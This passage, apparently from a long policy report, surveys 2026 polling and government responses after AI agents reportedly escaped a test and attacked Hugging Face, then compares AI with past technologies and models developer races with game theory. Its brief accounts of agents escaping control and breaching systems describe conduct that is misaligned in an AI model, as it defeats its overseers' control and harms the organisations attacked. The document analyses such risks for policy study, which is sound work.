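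Most of this had little to do with escaping agents. Axios blames fear for jobs, electricity bills and the environment, along with resentment of the people getting rich. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. In the same survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent, returning only to about its 2023 level. Nearly half of adults under 30 held that view (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Young adults' concern also stands out in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and they too are worried about work. The share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t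 Want It in Charge* (2026). That period includes nearly two years of other events as well as the attack.

Liberals have become more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. If the year's events had been unmistakable, concern should have risen in both groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. People may be starting to take their view of AI from their party, which would make the next incident less likely to persuade them.

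The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from a few weeks later, in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Someone can be concerned about a risk without thinking it high. In the second poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, which is the danger the year's incidents illustrated. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how many people learned of this danger from the incidents.

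Support for slowing down is broader than support for stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development without stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent said bad. In the Opinium poll, 37 per cent of British adults wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop developing them. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a Politico survey of six Western countries, in which support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain.

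Polls taken before any AI agent attacked Hugging Face cannot show what the incidents changed, but they do show that most Americans already favoured caution. In December 2025, eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement. In March 2026, 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to an Ipsos poll quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to include.

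Public agreement made little difference to federal law, which suggests that it was never the main thing missing. People may tell a pollster one thing about AI and then vote on the price of petrol. Politicians also have little to gain from the issue at present. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. Only 31 per cent approve of Trump's handling of AI, but a candidate who attacked him on it could not count on voters to prefer the alternative.

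Opposition has had more effect where the harms are local. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 after resistance from nearby residents, according to a count by the data service Heatmap Pro, cited by Axios. These cancellations slow AI a little, but the residents were mostly concerned about electricity bills and noise, and they acted without an AI incident to prompt them.

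### What American governments did

Several of the measures that people cite as responses to the attack began before it. In rough order of date, the main ones are:

| Measure | When | Did the attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of frontier models | Signed in September and December 2025 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed before the attack | No |
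| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack | Probably not |
| Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Announced on 3 September | Perhaps in part |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Early September | Yes |
| California's new AI laws | September | At most in part |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Indirectly |

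Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others began before the public knew of the attack. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, after weeks of news about rogue agents. The incident may have widened it or made it more urgent, without having started it.

California's September laws came after the attack, but legislators had to introduce that year's bills by February. The attack could have won votes or prompted a late amendment, but it could not have been the reason anyone wrote the bills. It also could not have prompted the older state laws, whose sponsors used it to argue that they had been right. Legislators in three states had acted on expected harm, which is a serious exception to the claim that governments always wait for a disaster. However, those laws mostly require companies to disclose information and don't slow them down.

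Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened his inquiry because of the breach at Hugging Face. No other measure on the list was as clearly caused by an incident. The inquiry is also one of the mildest measures, since a senator's inquiry can embarrass a company but cannot restrict it.

The Accord is harder to judge. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and set up a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump described the document as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, and that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The attack probably contributed to the Accord through its effect on the companies. It helped persuade Amodei to call publicly for pacing, other executives partly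 agreed, and the White House meeting came 17 days after his essay. If that is how it happened, the attack changed the developers' positions a great deal but the president's very little, since he accepted a pledge that required nothing of him and continued to oppose a slowdown.

Congress passed no law in response. The Straits Times noted in September that the House was in recess until November, so a quick reaction was unlikely whatever its members thought. At the start of December, the Sanders and Casar bill was about to lapse, and other federal proposals had largely stalled. In 2027, a new Congress could still act on the attack. The National Defense Education Act became law almost eleven months after Sputnik, and by the start of December fewer than five months had passed since July.

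In her annual speech in September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed the calls for a pause. Digi24 quotes her as saying that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europeans should be too. She was responding to the developers' warnings and did not cite the incident itself as her reason. Companies acted faster than any government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training or testing over the summer.

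### The November outages

In mid-November a series of technical failures hit the United States, and many people suspected AI. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes them day by day. On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly a day. On the 13th the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country for almost five hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. JPMorgan Chase had trouble on the 16th, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) did on the 17th.

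Posts on social media had predicted a global cyberattack for 17 November, in which hackers would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet for three months. When real failures occurred that day, people connected them to the prediction. Some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

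Officials denied that anyone had attacked the country. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as ruling out both a cyberattack and coordinated action by another state. Trump said, "It's fine." Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as putting his confidence at 98 per cent, while an unnamed Republican senator said that if it was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world.

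The published explanations mostly support the officials. Microsoft traced its failure to a software bug dating from July, extra traffic and a temporary capacity shortage, and found no sign of a cyberattack or AI interference. A faulty router stopped the flights. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Some experts still thought there had to be a common cause. T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable". How improbable it was depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that outages serious enough to make national news happen independently, once a week on average. Six or more would then fall in the same week about once in 32 years. But after two enormous outages, journalists also report small ones, such as the hour for which the National Weather Service's website was down.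 If the looser standard yields three a week on average, six or more will occur in about one week in twelve. These rates are invented, but they show that much of the apparent coincidence can come from frightened journalists reporting smaller failures. Herbert Lin of Stanford University was more cautious, saying that a common agent was very unlikely but that nobody could yet rule it out.

AI may have contributed to the outages without attacking anything. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds so many flaws at once that companies and agencies must rush to repair their systems, which puts them under great strain. *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes the trouble at the banks and the NSA to such repairs. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance,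 and JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a bug. Their statements are consistent with the theory, since maintenance often means installing repairs, but they don't confirm it. The theory doesn't fit the grounded flights at all.

The Cato Institute argues that blaming AI too quickly will push legislators towards heavy-handed rules or outright bans. It also cites reports that automated accounts had spread the claim that AI was responsible. A false attribution could give campaigners the shock that the real attack in July had not provided, and any law that resulted would be vulnerable to repeal once the truth was known.

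The opposite mistake, taking an attack for a technical fault, is just as possible. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University pointed out that if small errors can bring down such important systems, deliberate attackers would find it even easier. In its first days, an attack by AI agents could look much like the week of 12 November, with separate failures, a plausible technical fault behind each, and officials urging calm before anyone had finished investigating. METR's researchers needed three visits and more than a thousand transcripts to work out what had happened in July, even with the cooperation of the company that ran the agents. Investigators of an attack on a bank or an airline would start without the transcripts and might not know that any existed.

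## How earlier technologies came to be restrained

Both sides of the dispute appeal to history. Russell cites Chernobyl in predicting that leaders will wait for a disaster, while Grace cites recombinant DNA and ozone depletion as dangers that people took seriously without an alarm. For these cases, as well as thalidomide and nuclear weapons, it is well documented when experts knew of the danger, when harm appeared and when anyone acted.

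### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, her instructor feared that an escaped strain could spread cancer, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). He postponed the experiment because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

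By 1973 researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone observed the moratorium.

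In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their agreement that most work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers on leaving, and bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. Some experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The scientists wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as they learned more.

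The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. Some experiments required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law regulating the research, but the NIH paid for most of it and could enforce the guidelines by withholding money.

This case is the clearest counterexample to the claim that people act only after a disaster, because the scientists acted before anyone had been hurt. It may also have been a false alarm. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's finding that the feared dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The precaution held back little research, though, since the full moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a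 small part of biology.

Commercial competition weakened the scientists' restraint. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Yi reports that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Critics also object that scientists kept the decision largely to themselves. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually creates distrust.

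Asilomar also left out biological weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly building up a large weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The scientists at Asilomar could restrain one another's published research but had no influence over secret military work.

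### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promoted research, monitoring and cooperation. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed because the convention contained no controls on the chemicals. But EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains that the convention let the United Nations Environment Programme start negotiations on controls.

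Eight weeks later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. According to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the team had worried that its measurements were wrong. The team decided to publish after seeing larger losses in 1983 and 1984, by which time a second base had also detected a decline. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which developed countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

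People disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol counts as acting before harm. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that it was preventive action against "speculative future dangers", based on theories instead of proven facts. IISD says that the discovery of the ozone hole spurred governments to adopt controls. Both accounts can be right, because scientists had seen the hole but had not proved its cause when the negotiators signed. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988, six months after the signing, and says that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty.

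Governments therefore did more as the evidence improved. The theory led to an American ban on sprays and an agreement to do research. The discovery of the hole led to a 50 per cent cut, and the proof led to a complete phase-out, agreed in 1990. None of these steps required identifiable victims. The case can fairly be cited in support of early action on AI, but also in support of tightening restrictions as evidence accumulates.

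The negotiators also had some luck. CFCs had thousands of uses, and Benedick says that powerful industries opposed meaningful controls. But few companies made CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, got only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes. Governments didn't know at the start how cheap those substitutes would be. DeSombre writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that when negotiations began, both the damage and the cost of preventing it were uncertain.

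### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness, although the company had not tested it on pregnant women. More than 10,000 children in dozens of countries were born with severe deformities before doctors identified the cause in late 1961.

Few of those births were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug. She thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Her power to refuse came from a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans.

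Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. His 1961 bill would have limited drug patents and made companies prove that their drugs worked. By the early summer of 1962, its opponents had weakened it badly. On 15 July, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide off the American market, and that the drug had caused birth defects abroad. Congress then restored much of what had been cut from the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

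The new law was not well suited to preventing another disaster like thalidomide. It required drugs to work, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, so that rule would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver had written the rule to stop companies from selling expensive medicines that did nothing. Other provisions were more relevant, since companies now needed the FDA's approval and could no longer start selling a drug because the agency had failed to object in time. Congress left out the proposed limits on patents, which were harder to present as protection for patients.

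The rule on effectiveness still did a lot of good. When the FDA reviewed medicines already on sale, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. A disaster can help pass a law that would not have prevented it, and that law could as easily be bad as good.

### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw its use in explosives, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. Most other scientists showed little interest for at least five years. After the discovery of fission in 1938, Szilard and his allies persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany.

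In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and suggested that the United States pursue one. Campaigners for a halt to AI should find this the most worrying precedent, because an early and accurate warning helped start a race, even though Germany never came close to building a bomb.

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people, and nobody could then call the danger speculative. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, including uranium mining, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it was also building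 its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The plan failed even though it was detailed and followed an enormous disaster.

Limits on nuclear testing came much later. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb proved more than twice as powerful as expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Protests against fallout grew, and the nuclear powers stopped testing from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Ten months later the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

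The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public, although France and China refused to join and tested in the open air. It did little to slow the arms race, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. The nuclear powers that signed had given up the part of their programmes that voters could see and that was easiest to do without. An AI agreement could go the same way if it stopped embarrassing incidents while leaving developers free to build more capable models.

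### Nuclear power

Officials knew that a nuclear reactor accident could kill many people. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites a 1975 US government study that put the worst case at 3,000 deaths soon after an accident and up to 60,000 more from cancer.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that built the reactor warned that the same mistake could be much more serious at another plant. Their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake in March 1979. About half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died from it.

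Ortega bases his proposal for reporting AI incidents partly on nuclear power. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write out its argument that the model posed no serious threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument, even if no one was harmed. A near miss like the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would therefore count. The attack on Hugging Face might not, because the proposal covers publicly released models and OpenAI's agents got out during a test.

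After Three Mile Island, American regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. They demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The accident also worsened a decline in nuclear construction that had already begun in the United States. Power companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and in 1978 they placed their last orders for decades. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, and its parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010, but several are still running.

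The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse. Two workers died within hours, and Ortega cites an estimate of 4,000 eventual deaths from cancer. The Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same design but kept most of them running, including the remaining ones at Chernobyl, the last of which closed in 2000. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and had shut all its plants by 1990, while France went on building them. Austria had voted in 1978, before either accident, not to switch on a finished reactor. Each country's response depended more on its politics and its need for electricity than on how badly the accident had affected it.

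Russell's comparison with Chernobyl is therefore less encouraging than it sounds, even for someone who thinks a disaster would force governments to act. Chernobyl did not lead to a worldwide halt to nuclear power, or even a common policy on whether to use it. Within five months, governments did adopt a treaty requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, so the negotiators had a text to start from.

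### Why a disaster favours an existing plan

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises an explanation for this pattern that the political scientist John Kingdon offered in 1984. In his account, three things happen more or less separately: problems compete for officials' attention, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A window for new policy opens when all three come together. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but attention fades quickly and drafting a workable law takes time, so politicians who want to act before the window closes will usually use a proposal that somebody has already written.

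Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Kefauver's bill and the treaty on nuclear accidents had similar histories. The Vienna Convention had set no limits on CFCs, but it had settled where governments would negotiate them.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined "focusing event" more strictly than Kingdon did. In his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, cause or reveal harm to a definable place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much influence one will have.

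Many disasters have very little effect on policy. In a lecture, Birkland said that he could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as events such as the Northridge earthquake of 1994. The effect depends partly on who is ready to use the event. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) finds that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster, and that the result depends on which groups are involved. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom change policy because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Baruch Plan shows that the same limit applies between countries, where having a proposal ready does not help if a government that can block it wants something else.

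A new law isn't proof that officials have learned anything, either. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. They studied COVID-19, which dominated the attention of Congress and the press but did not fit Birkland's definition, because it spread gradually and experts had long expected a pandemic. By 2021 they had found little learning that would help with similar dangers in future.

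AI incidents might follow either pattern. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, but the damage was small and specialists had predicted something like it. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a window for new policy, and that repeated experience of a problem more often does. The mild response to one attack is therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond to repeated attacks. When a window opens, the available drafts will include Sanders and Casar's bill, MIRI's treaty and Amodei's five principles. These would have very different effects, so it matters a good deal which ones officials already understand and support.

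### What made restraint easier

| Case | Danger known | Harm seen | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None | Moratorium in 1974, rules in 1975–76 | Research continued, and the rules later loosened |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | Ozone hole reported in 1985 | Vienna Convention in 1985, limits in 1987 | CFC production almost ended |
| Thalidomide | 1961, from the births | More than 10,000 children | US drug law in 1962 | Stricter testing and approval |
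| Nuclear weapons | 1934 | Bombings in 1945, fallout in 1954 | Baruch Plan in 1946, test ban in 1963 | The plan failed, and arsenals grew despite the ban |
| Nuclear power | By 1975 | Accidents in 1979 and 1986 | Safety rules, and closures in some countries | Very different from country to country |

Restraint was easiest where people could get most of what they wanted another way. Refrigerators could run on other gases, biologists could use weakened bacteria, and doctors had other sedatives. But a country that wanted a nuclear deterrent had no substitute for the bomb.

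Restraint was also easier when few people had to be persuaded. The first genetic engineers worked in a small number of laboratories, and most of the laboratories in the United States depended on one source of money. Three governments were enough for a useful test ban. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it depended mainly on two countries.

Ease of checking mattered most in the nuclear negotiations. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. That difference shaped what the test ban covered. The FDA had a simpler task, because a company that wanted to sell a drug had to bring its evidence to the agency.

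Military value seems to have been the greatest obstacle. The Baruch Plan required governments to give up a decisive weapon and failed, whereas the test ban let them keep it. Asilomar succeeded partly because it left out weapons. But we can't tell from five cases how much each condition mattered on its own. The ozone treaty had good substitutes, few producers and no military opposition, and any of the three could explain its success.

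### Why five cases cannot give a rate

The table's five cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often society acts before serious harm. Two of them, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, can be counted as successes. Even if the five were a random sample of dangerous technologies, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 85 per cent. The count also depends on a disputed judgement about the ozone hole.

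These cases aren't a random sample, because people remember them for a dramatic event or a famous agreement that followed. Precautions that quietly worked leave little trace, as do ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong. The historical record also can't include a technology whose first disaster killed everyone, so it makes waiting look safer than it would be for a danger that allows no second attempt.

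AI Impacts has tried to find closer precedents. It looks for efforts, begun at least 15 years ahead, to address a new kind of danger that was hard to predict and that few respected scientists worried about. The efforts must also have offered little chance to learn along the way and few benefits if the danger never arrived. Szilard's secret patent fits fairly well. If such cases are rare, it might be because people seldom try to act so early or because their attempts usually fail, and only the second would be a reason for pessimism. The AI debate of 2026 no longer fits these criteria closely, since many respected scientists are worried and developers can study misbehaving models.

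### Where the likeness to AI fails

In 1975, biologists could make their experiments safer by using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. AI developers can isolate a model from the internet, but the skills that make it useful are often the ones that would help it escape. No single public body pays for most frontier AI research, so nobody has the power over AI developers that the NIH's funding gave it over geneticists.

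AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont, which could do without its CFC business with little harm. Frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Older models and specialised systems could replace them for many users, but not for a company or an army that wants the most capable system available.

The United States could protect most of its citizens from thalidomide by keeping it off the market. A country that banned a dangerous AI model could still suffer if a foreign developer lost control of it. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. But CFCs did their damage over decades, which gave governments time to strengthen the Montreal Protocol. Its first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, and governments had tightened them twice by 1992.

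Nuclear technology has the military value that many people expect advanced AI to have, but it changes slowly. A power station takes years to build, and a bomb needs rare materials that few countries can produce. Training a frontier model also requires scarce equipment, but the trained model is a file that a thief could copy, and its developer may begin work on a better one within weeks. The test ban came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, which would be a very long time in AI.

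## Why rivals race, and whether one company can slow down alone

In the earlier cases, restraint was easier when few people had to agree to it. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, which should make restraint easier in AI too. But two developers can end up racing even when both would prefer to be careful. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

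### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to be careful or fast. Each values winning the race at 100, a win by its rival at 20, and a catastrophe, which would hit them both, at 0. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent.
- If only one is fast, it beats the careful one 90 per cent of the time, and the risk is 30 per cent.
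- If both are fast, the odds of winning are even again, and the risk is 40 per cent.

If both developers are careful, each can expect 60 without a catastrophe, halfway between 100 and 20. They have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one, so the expected value for each is 57. If only one is fast, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 70 per cent. The fast developer can expect 92 without a catastrophe, for an expected value of 64.4, while its careful rival can expect 28, for an expected value of 19.6. If both are fast, each can again expect 60 without a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one is 60 per cent, so the expected value for each is 36.

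A developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, going fast gets it 64.4 instead of 57, and if the rival is fast, it gets 36 instead of 19.6. Both therefore race and get 36 each, although each would have got 57 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because a developer that trusted its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

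Now suppose that racing is more dangerous. The last two columns raise the risk to 50 per cent if one developer is fast and 60 per cent if both are:

| Developer | Rival | Risk | Developer's expected value | Higher risk | Expected value at higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 57 | 5% | 57 |
| Fast | Careful | 30% | 64.4 | 50% | 46 |
| Careful | Fast | 30% | 19.6 | 50% | 14 |
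| Fast | Fast | 40% | 36 | 60% | 24 |

A developer with a careful rival should now be careful too, because racing alone would bring it only 46. But if the rival races, racing is still better, by 24 to 14. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either could catch a hare alone. Each developer's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful.

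An incident can change the first game into the second by persuading developers that racing is more dangerous than they thought. In this example, the game changes when they put the risk from a lone racer above about 38 per cent. They still need some assurance about each other, though less as the risk they perceive rises. At the higher risk in the table, a developer should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that its rival will be. If the risks were 60 and 70 per cent, a 25 per cent chance would be enough. A public incident helps more, because a developer that learned of the danger privately would not know whether its rival had drawn the same conclusion.

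### Which game the real race resembles

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, give a general rule for telling the two games apart. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful side still beats a fast one, and *c* the expected cost of the dangers that racing creates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

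(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a developer gains by racing against a careful rival. With the figures above, it is 0.4 × 80, or 32. If the developer loses more than that by racing, mutual caution becomes stable. Abraham and colleagues wrote the model for two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two companies.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which someone might build AGI in any of them. Each side can then promise to be careful until the other speeds up, and to race from then on. That threat works best when the race is likely to go on for a long time and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Developers have less reason to keep an agreement if they believe the next round may well be the last, which suggests that it would be easier to start one early.

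People disagree about which game best describes the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also be likely to lead to war or loss of control, so countries that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly objects to the usual excuse for racing, that if one developer doesn't build AGI, another will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

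Their underlying disagreement is about the numbers in the table, which nobody can measure. Two rivals in the same market will see different payoffs if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other puts it at 50 per cent.

### The race to the precipice

There are more than two AI developers, and each can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

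A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The developers in the first example, who valued a rival's win at 20 out of 100, would have an enmity of 0.8.

Suppose that no team knows how able any of them is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

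*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

In this model, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the level of safety precautions. The parameter *μ* sets how much ability matters relative to cutting corners, and a larger *μ* makes the race safer. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

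The most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* set to 2, there is no risk if neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. Teams have a reason to skimp on safety when they know they are weak, or when they are leading and can see a rival close behind.

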